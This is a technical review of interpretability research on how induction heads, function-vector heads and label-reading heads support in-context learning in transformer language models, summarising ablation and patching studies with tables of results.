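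The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased it, probably because the damaged model predicted worse from other information and so had more to gain from the context. Olsson and colleagues kept every attention pattern fixed when they removed a head, so an induction head still attended to the right place without the previous-token head it relied on. These ablations therefore understate how much previous-token heads matter. For small models with MLPs, the researchers rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium, because an MLP may depend on several heads at once. They did not run a full set of ablations on the large models, which would have required much more computation.

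For large models they instead looked at what individual induction heads do on meaningful text. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped with translation by attending, partway through the French or German version of a sentence, to the word in an earlier version that had to be translated next. Another handled lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current line. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the definition of an induction head. However, these are selected examples, so they give little evidence of how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

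The remaining two arguments rest on small models. In a two-layer attention-only model, the only obvious alternative to induction heads is ordinary copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and learn little from context. Models of all sizes go through the same abrupt change, so Olsson and colleagues thought it simplest to assume the same cause. The best reason to doubt this, which they also noted, is that larger models have room for other kinds of composing heads that could form at the same time. For large models, then, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests mainly on correlation.

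### Matching similar tokens and copying whole words

The translation and labelling heads match tokens that are similar in some respect rather than identical. Olsson and colleagues write this as A\* B\* … A → B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. The circuit can do this because W_QK P only has to give similar pairs a high score. If earlier layers have already represented an English word and its French equivalent as vectors in similar directions, ordinary matching will pair them.

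In a 2026 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, such a head attended back to the line break after "dream" when a line of verse ended in "gleam". Splitting the attention score into pairs of query and key features showed that the match involved a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. In a head that copies exactly, the main pair would be a query feature for "the current token is X" and a key feature for "the token before this one was X".

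Induction heads also differ in how much text they match. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) investigates why models have so many of them that seem to do the same thing, and finds that some respond to long repeated passages and others to short ones.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, further divided induction heads into token-level and concept-level heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two kinds attend to different parts of words that take several tokens, such as "windowpane", which Llama-2-7B splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy this word, token-level heads attend to "window", the next token, while concept-level heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where the residual stream is more likely to hold the meaning of the whole word. To find the concept-level heads, Feucht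 and colleagues used pairs of prompts that ended with the first token of such a word. Only one prompt in each pair also contained the whole word earlier. They took each head's output from that prompt, at the position just before the final token, patched it into the other prompt, and measured whether the word's second token became more likely.

After its main token-level heads were ablated, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Ablating its main concept-level heads instead made it worse at translation and synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Either group alone was enough to copy ordinary English words. With 32 token-level heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence when asked to repeat it. Llama-3-8B, after the same ablation, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. In Pythia-6.9B, the results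 of ablating token-level heads were less clear. For single-token words, ablating concept-level heads still hurt translation more than exact copying, but the difference was smaller.

### Statistical induction heads

When a prompt contains several earlier copies of A followed by different tokens, an induction head divides its attention among the matches, and its output estimates how often each token follows A.

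Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this with Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a different chain with random probabilities, so a model could learn those probabilities only from the sequence itself. If state j has followed state i c_ij times, N_i is the number of transitions seen from i, and there are k states, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

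(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

The added 1 and k reflect the assumption that all sets of transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand.

For example, take three states and the sequence A B A C A B C A B B A. The current state is A, which B has followed three times and C once. The best estimates for the next state are 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A. The positions just after an earlier A are 2, 4, 6 and 9, which hold B, C, B and B. A head that attends equally to only these four positions gives 3/4 to B, 1/4 to C and nothing to A. These probabilities are slightly overconfident, but they approach the best estimates as the sequence gets longer. Counting how often each state appears would make A the most likely continuation, at 5/11, even though A has never followed A.

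The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the four positions each score 3 higher than the other seven, they each get 0.23 of the attention, or 0.92 in total, and the other seven share the remaining 0.08.

Edelman and colleagues wrote down matrices that do this. Their construction divides the residual stream into three blocks of k numbers. One block holds the current state, and the previous-token head copies the preceding state into another. The induction head matches its query from the current-state block against keys from the preceding-state block and writes the result in the third. Two-layer models trained on the task developed the same attention patterns and came close to the best possible loss, while one-layer models failed.

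The same idea extends to chains in which the next state depends on the last k states. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for any k. But training may not find such a solution. When the next state depended on the last two states, Edelman and colleagues' attention-only models needed more than one head per layer to do better than a model that used only the last state.

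Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, described a simplified version of the circuit with two numbers, δ and β. The previous-token head gives the preceding position a score of δ and every other position 0. The induction head's score for a position is β times the share of the previous-token head's attention from that position that goes to copies of the current state. Both numbers must be large for the induction head to concentrate its attention on the match. In the 20-token prompt above, with β = 6, the match gets about 0.95 of the induction head's attention if the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position. If δ is only 3, the previous-token head at position 8 gives position 7 just 0.74 of its attention, and the match gets about 0.8 of the induction head's.

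Gibson and colleagues also found that a transformer can use the context without an induction head. When they trained a two-layer model with MLPs on fewer than about 94 different chains, it memorised them. Its second attention layer spread attention over the whole sequence and averaged information about neighbouring pairs. The last MLP used this average to identify the chain and retrieve its probabilities. Patching the average from one chain's sequence into another's made the model predict as if the second sequence came from the first chain. An induction head, by contrast, can handle chains the model has never seen.

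### Induction in both directions

Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, and they can attend to both earlier and later positions. The usual induction circuit wouldn't work in them because it builds its query from the current token, which is hidden here, and every masked position has the same embedding.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with the same architecture and data. They tested both on 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much the repeat raised the log probability of the correct token. One-layer models of both kinds gained almost nothing. The two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when the other copy of the sequence came earlier and 4.07 when it came later.

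The circuit predicts a masked token from its neighbours. Suppose X A Y appears in one place and X [MASK] Y in another. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes information about X at both A and [MASK], and a next-token head writes information about Y at both. Induction heads in the second layer match this information between the two positions and copy A to the masked one.

Catruna and Radoi confirmed this by splitting the attention scores into terms, after removing layer normalisation from the models and fine-tuning them to recover. In the earlier composition notation, an ordinary induction head relies on e_iᵀ W_QK w_j, where only the key comes from an earlier head. In the diffusion models, the largest term was w_iᵀ W_QK w_j, where the same neighbour head supplies both the query and the key. Across the selected induction heads, this term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score,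 and no other term reached 2.4. The OV circuits copied imperfectly. In the head the researchers examined most closely, the attended token got the highest logit for only about one token in five.

They also gave the models two conflicting passages, one that matched only the left neighbour and supported A, and one that matched only the right neighbour and supported B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A.

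The diffusion models' advantage also comes from having both neighbours visible. The two-layer diffusion models gained 4.39 nats with the nearby tokens on both sides visible, but 2.23 with only those on the left visible. The next-token models gained 3.46.

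## Induction heads and function-vector heads in few-shot prompts

Induction heads copy tokens from the prompt, but many few-shot tasks need an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo". Its parameters already associate Cairo with Egypt, so the examples only need to show that the task is to name capitals. In 2023, two research groups found that a single vector can represent the task, and one of them traced the vector to a small set of attention heads.

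### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite. They recorded each head's output at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and averaged it over many prompts for the same task. The effects of each prompt's particular words tend to cancel in the average, leaving what the prompts have in common, which is mainly the task.

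To find the heads that carry the task, they shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer followed a rule. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt but replaced one head's output at the last token with ō_h, its average over intact prompts for that task. The head's score is the gain in the probability of the correct answer:

score of head h = p(correct | shuffled prompt, output of h set to ō_h) − p(correct | shuffled prompt)

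For example, if the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The head's function-vector score is its average score over prompts and tasks.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring of 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v = Σ_h ō_h

They then added v to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives percent accuracy on six tasks. It covers only questions the model answered correctly with ten intact examples, so it shows how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores.

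| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence of the form 'The word "x", means', it gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. With the vector, it gave opposites about half the time even when the sentence was worded to elicit a synonym. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that later layers use it to select what to do with the word, and that it doesn't contain the answer.

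Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar using the whole residual stream. They showed the model some examples followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →", and recorded the stream at the arrow after an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a real query without examples and put the recorded vector in the same place. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense but the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. However, this method doesn't show which heads produced the vector.

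### Two scores for every head

Yin and Steinhardt compared how much induction heads and function-vector heads matter for few-shot learning in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a function-vector score and an induction score. For the induction score, they used repeated random tokens, much as Olsson and colleagues did.

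The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Ablating a large group of one kind will therefore also remove many heads of the other.

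The size of a head may affect how well it can carry information about a task. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B had the highest function-vector scores, and their heads have 256 and 128 dimensions, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. Pythia-2.8B, with 80 dimensions per head, was the only model in which adding function vectors did not restore most of the accuracy lost on shuffled prompts. But Llama 2 7B has 128 dimensions per head and low scores, so the pattern is only suggestive.

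### Ablating each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to compute function-vector scores and 19 others to test the effect of ablation. The test tasks included translation, naming a person's occupation and choosing the first item in a list. They ranked the heads by one score, mean-ablated the top 1–20%, and compared the result with that of ablating random heads.

Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. To test whether heads that belonged to both groups explained these results, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations for each type, but spared any head in the top 2% by the other type's score.

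In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, while ablating the remaining induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The paper plots these accuracies without listing their values, but the order of the curves is clear.

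The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated both tests, with the exclusion rule, on newly trained models, and its results help explain why the two measures disagree. After the first few tokens of a text, ablating function-vector heads increased the loss by a roughly constant amount at each position, while ablating induction heads increased it more at later positions. The token-loss difference cancels any increase that is the same at every position, so it can miss a component that helps throughout a text.

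The same study found that the balance between the two kinds of head depends on how a model is trained. It compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with one "grown" by duplicating layers during training and one "looped" by running some layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered most for few-shot performance in all three. But ablating many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

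One reason for caution about the comparison is that the function-vector score already measures how much a head's output helps with few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Heads chosen by the function-vector score therefore have an advantage in a test of few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. A 2026 paper, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, ranks heads by how far their average output on a task's prompts departs from their average on ordinary text. This ranking may avoid the problem because it doesn't use the correct answers.

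The other is that ablating a group of heads shows only their net effect. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on tasks with a hidden rule, such as labelling a pair of digits A if their sum exceeds 7 and B otherwise. Among heads that responded to the examples' labels, some ("writers") supported the correct answer and others ("cancellers") opposed it. In Pythia-410M, ablating the writers reduced the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25 on one family of rules, and ablating the cancellers increased them by 0.29. Ablating both had almost no effect. Across all the models and rules, ablating the cancellers increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

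Wang selected heads by their direct effect on the labels' logits, so these aren't quite the function-vector heads of the earlier studies. The models were also weak at the tasks, with Pythia-410M improving only from 54.6% to 61.4% when chance was about 50%. Still, the result shows that a group of heads can have a small net effect even if its members matter a great deal. This could also be true of the induction heads that seemed no more important than random ones.

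### Why earlier ablations credited induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt say earlier studies reached a different conclusion because they measured the token-loss difference, didn't separate overlapping heads, and often used small models. This explains Olsson and colleagues' conclusion well, because their claim was about the token-loss difference and their strongest evidence came from small models.

It works less well for Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt used. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed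 by a profession. The models scored about 50% without examples. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples, before and after interventions on 3% of heads.

| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
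| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so disruption to important layers doesn't fully explain the damage. Ablating induction heads also hurt performance on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to distinguish subjective from objective sentences, ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores removed 63.8% of the benefit of examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

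Neither the choice of measure nor the size of the models can explain these results. Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads might, because Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads. But ablating 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, about ten heads, reduced accuracy on the letter task from 91.3% to 59.7%. If the overlap in Llama-3-8B is similar to that in Yin and Steinhardt's models, only one or two of those ten would be among the top function-vector heads, and it would be surprising if they caused most of the drop.

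Crosbie and Shutova's other intervention left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This did about as much damage as ablation, but it also stopped the final colon from attending to the labels in the examples. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads, too, attend mainly to the examples' answers, so the intervention would disable both kinds of head and can't separate their effects.

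The tasks may explain more of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the correct label always appears in the prompt, so a head can help by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks need a word that isn't in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that the effect of ablating induction heads can also depend on which label is correct. Ablation made Llama-3.1-8B worse at recognising sequences with a pattern, but the results for sequences without one were mixed. Applying the exclusion rule to Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would test more directly whether the tasks explain the disagreement.

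Some few-shot tasks also depend on heads outside both groups. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition in which every answer in the examples is one too high, as in "1 + 1 = 3". With 16 examples, the model followed this rule 86% of the time. Ablating six heads made it give the ordinary sum every time. These heads together write "add one" to the residual stream, and none of them is a function-vector head.

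### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads in the seven Pythia models during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the first induction heads appeared and continued to improve as function-vector scores grew.

Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction first helps heads learn the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions throughout, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores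 also matter for few-shot accuracy.

If function-vector heads need strong induction heads in order to form, preventing strong induction heads should also prevent function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model without the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. At step 5,000, the model completed repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. Only one of the 128 heads in the model trained without induction-predictable tokens ever attended strongly to the token an induction head would copy during training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

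Function-vector heads still formed in the model trained without copying, and its few-shot performance still depended on them. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, this model scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's success came from repeating an answer that happened to appear in the examples. When the researchers removed such examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the model trained without copying scored 22.1%. By contrast, on tasks whose answer is always in the prompt, the model trained without copying usually did worse. This supports the view that induction heads matter more for the kind of task Crosbie and Shutova used.

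The accuracies are low, the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and some weak induction behaviour remained. But the result is good evidence that function-vector heads can form without many strong induction heads forming first, even if the same heads often perform both functions in turn during ordinary training.

### Induction scores and actual dependence

A high induction score shows that a head behaves in a certain way on repeated text, but not that the model relies on it for other tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested the difference by trying to increase induction scores through the training data. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on four curricula:

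- **Natural:** ordinary text only.
- **Forward:** ordinary text mixed with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens.
- **Backward:** the same, but with the second copy in reverse order.
- **Balanced:** a random mixture of forward and backward snippets.

The probability of inserting a snippet before each piece of ordinary text fell steadily from 50% to zero over training. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps at the same sequence length, so they used the same amount of computation.

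In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network and in slightly greater numbers. They didn't improve few-shot performance. The curricula scored about the same on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 simple tasks like those used to study function vectors, the natural curriculum was clearly best at a billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score, which is one head per layer in models this small. The table gives the percentage change in simple-task score, first for this ablation and then for ablating the same number of random heads.

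| Curriculum | 0.13B model | 0.5B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Forward | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Backward | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Balanced | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Ablating induction heads hurt the natural models most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on snippets makes induction more visible without making the model depend on it more, perhaps because the training creates several heads that can replace one another.

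The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. At a billion parameters, the natural model had earlier and broader induction activity and also a larger drop from ablation, so more induction activity did accompany greater dependence on induction heads. The two diverged only in the smaller models, where the measurements were so noisy that ablating random heads improved one model's score by 17%. At half a billion parameters, subtracting the effect of random ablation leaves a larger drop for the forward curriculum (14.1 points) than for the natural one (10.4). The study also didn't exclude function-vector heads from ablation, so some of the ablated heads may have mattered for reasons other than copying.

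The experiment does show that adding copying practice to the training data can increase induction scores without improving few-shot learning. Comparisons between existing models also give little reason to treat the score as a measure of ability. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), models with a higher top induction score tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 came from only eight small models and could easily be due to chance. The study also found that ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head reduced copying about as much as ablating the head, or more.

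## How labels are stored and retrieved in a few-shot prompt

Ablations show which heads matter for few-shot accuracy, but not how those heads work together. Gao and Gao traced a full path from examples to answer in the task described earlier, where a model sees up to twelve examples and then labels a sentence with an invented word such as "foo" or "bar". The model stores the class of each example sentence, such as praise or complaint, at the label that follows it. At the arrow after the final, unlabelled sentence, later heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches that sentence and copy those labels.

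Gao and Gao worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and repeated many of the experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 1 nat, the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. In most experiments, they patched activations between two prompts that match token for token except in one place. Their usual controls were random heads from the same layers and random directions of the same length. They also retested the selected heads on new prompts.

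### Earlier evidence about label tokens

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) stopped label words from attending to the text before them in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Blocking this attention in the first five layers often changed the models' answers. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking it for randomly chosen other words, changed little. In the later layers, the final token's attention to each label predicted fairly well which label the model would choose.

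In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single task vector, like those Hendel and colleagues found, exists when a rule takes several examples to learn. LLaMA-7B had to answer 1 for strings of more than five letters and 0 for shorter ones. It got 78% right with intact examples. Patching in a single vector at the last token gave only 57% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Patching the residual stream at all the examples' answers, in a prompt whose own answers were random, gave 66%.

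A model can also use the examples without its final token attending directly to their labels. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) blocked that attention in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points from 68.6%, while cutting random connections lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Removing the examples altogether lowered it by 17.9 points, so some of their benefit must have reached the answer another way. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) likewise found that reading from the examples' tokens explained only part of Gemma-2 2B's performance on five tasks.

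### What a label token stores

Gao and Gao add that the residual stream at a label token contains both the label's identity, which later heads read through their values, and the class of the preceding sentence, which they read through their keys.

A patching experiment tested whether the keys and values at the label tokens carry the label's identity. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt without changing the sentences reverses the correct answer. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original reduced the margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama, exactly as much as swapping the labels themselves did.

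As they point out, this perfect result proves nothing about the model. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so every other position starts with the same embedding in both. In the first layer, the patch replaces the keys and values at the labels with those from the exchanged prompt, so the attention and MLP outputs at every other position also match that prompt's. The same is true in each later layer, up to the logits. An untrained transformer would therefore give the same result.

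Patching only some layers, or only the values, can fail, so a success is informative. In Qwen, the label tokens' values in layers 21–29 accounted for 86% of the effect. In the eight heads that attended most selectively to matching labels, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching the keys raised it by 0.56. Patching random sets of heads changed it by at most 0.03. Three of the 72 key-value groups in these layers accounted for about half of the effect, and one of those three accounted for a quarter.

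To find the stored class, Gao and Gao kept the labels and replaced one sentence in a six-example prompt with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" might follow a complaint instead of praise. This lowered Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats. The label tokens are identical in the two prompts, so any difference at those positions must have come through attention. According to the paper's text, patching the keys at those positions in layers 21–29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats, but its table of effects gives that number for keys and values together. The effects of keys and values are smaller but easier to distinguish in the eight selective heads, where the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and the values raised it by 0.10.

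As a control, they used a different sentence of the same class and length. This changed the margin by 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt changed it by more than 0.06. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the sentence's class, not its exact words. Changing the class had a much smaller effect in the other models, 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. In Llama, almost all of the effect went through the label tokens' keys and values in the middle layers.

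In Qwen, about twenty heads in layers 10–23 write each example's class into its label position. They attend from the label back to the words of its sentence and add a direction that separates the two classes, which later heads use through key composition. None of these heads accounted for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together accounted for 64–92%. Ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads, so the evidence for their role comes from patching.

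However many examples the prompt contained, the model failed on some rules, such as whether a word had an even number of letters or what its third letter was. It didn't represent these classes linearly at the arrow. When Gao and Gao added a class direction by hand to both the matching labels and the query, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it to only one of these didn't help. Because Gao and Gao supplied the class themselves, the result shows only that the later heads can use a class once the model represents it.

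### How later heads find the matching label

When Gao and Gao replaced the query sentence with one from the other class, Qwen's margin fell by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, accounted for 0.53 of this drop. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers accounted for less than 0.05.

The direction these two heads write has a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction the label tokens store. The two directions don't need to be similar, because a head's QK circuit can give a high score to any pair of directions. About 64% of what the two heads wrote lay in the space that later heads' queries use to tell the classes apart, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size. In SmolLM3 and Llama, this step involved more heads.

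About ninety heads in Qwen's upper layers then attend more to labels of the matching class. Gao and Gao call them readers. Suppose a prompt has N labels, n of which match. Setting the score of a non-matching label to zero, the softmax gives the matching labels a total share of

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + c)

where L is the score of a matching label and c = r + e^S. Here S is the score of the prompt's first position, and r is the combined weight of all the remaining tokens. The formula has three constants per head, but r and e^S enter only as a sum, so a fit can determine only L and c.

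For example, in a twelve-example prompt with two classes, a head with L = 3 and c = 40 gives the six matching labels a combined 0.72 of its attention. With six classes, only two labels match, and they receive 0.45. Qwen's most selective readers behaved roughly like this.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-example prompts with two, three, four and six classes. The formula was within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 Qwen heads and 124 of 125 Llama heads. This is a weak test, with two constants fitted to only four conditions, and an error of 0.1 is large for the many heads that put only a few hundredths of their attention on the labels.

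The formula's predictions for other prompts are more informative. With one example per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen examples, it rose to 0.15 and 0.13, though the researchers had predicted an error below 0.07. The formula overestimated the share for more than 90% of heads. As the number of matching labels increased, each head's attention to the first position and its total attention to those labels stayed roughly constant. One reader head gave matching labels 0.18 of its attention in total when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. The formula can't produce this with fixed constants, and Gao and Gao have no explanation for it.

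Ablating twenty readers together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Ablating any single reader lowered the margin by no more than 0.09. Gao and Gao suggest that the model needs so many readers because each has a weak output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

Their own test shows that this is not the whole explanation. Ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with one pair of invented labels and 0.50 with another. Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying by eight made things worse, so the seventeen must contribute something that the three lack.

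### The first position as a default

Whether the model gives a label depends on whether labels repeat, as well as on the number of examples. Gao and Gao compared four-example prompts that differed only in whether any label appeared twice. When none did, Qwen gave a label on only 10% of prompts, and the readers attended mostly to the first position. A label that appeared once could still be retrieved if other labels in the prompt repeated.

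Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeats by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Heads in layers 20–23 average this information at the final arrow, where it appears as a single direction in the residual stream. The stream's projection onto this direction was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they didn't. Ablating the sixteen heads lowered the projection from +18.3 to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads left it at +17.5. The sixteen heads therefore account for about half of the difference between repeating and non-repeating labels, and the source of the other half is unknown.

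Gao and Gao then added the direction to prompts without repeats, at the strength the model uses. In three readers, this lowered the score of the first position relative to matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats, while a random direction changed it by at most 0.2. The advantage of matching labels over non-matching ones rose by less than 0.5. The repeat signal, which they call a gate, therefore works mainly by shifting attention away from the first position.

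The signal's effect on the answer is harder to trace. With the sixteen repeat detectors ablated, adding the direction left the margin 0.58 nats higher than in the intact model. When the researchers also removed the direction from the twenty readers' queries, the margin was still 0.43 nats higher. Removing a random direction from those queries had no effect. Much of the signal's influence must therefore travel outside the readers' queries, or in a way this test misses.

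Heads need a default token to attend to because softmax attention shares always add up to one. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves this for a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, the first token's share of attention at every non-trigger position approaches one. If the head attended to ordinary tokens at those positions, its values would have to map those tokens to zero, and it couldn't then average them at the trigger. ReLU attention shares don't have to add up to one, so a model that uses them can solve the task without attending to the first token. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that the default appears in at least one layer, at some position.

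The theorem assumes a first token with no content. Qwen and SmolLM3 have no special start token, so their first position holds the prompt's first word. Zeroing the value at that position in Qwen's reader layers raised the loss by 0.33 nats when no label repeated and by 0.03 nats when labels did. Replacing that value with the one from another prompt raised the loss by 1.50 nats, so the position affects the output even though heads use it as a default.

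Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this default also stops information from different tokens mixing too much. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4, have a separate trained parameter to absorb spare attention. But according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token in these models can still receive a large share of attention.

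### Heads that suppress the latest label

Qwen also has heads that lower the probability of whichever label came last, which Gao and Gao call brakes. Ablating 24 of them, in layers 22–34, nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for 24 random heads. The readers' scores favour later labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first example to the last, and without the brakes the model tends to choose the most recent label.

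Such heads also occur in much smaller models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that, on repeated random tokens, lowers the probability of the token an induction head would copy. This head had the strongest such effect in the model and also suppressed copied names in a name-completion task.

Llama's suppressing heads would be easy to miss in single-head ablations. Ablating any one of the 288 heads changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. When the 24 heads whose individual ablations raised the margin most were ablated together, it rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

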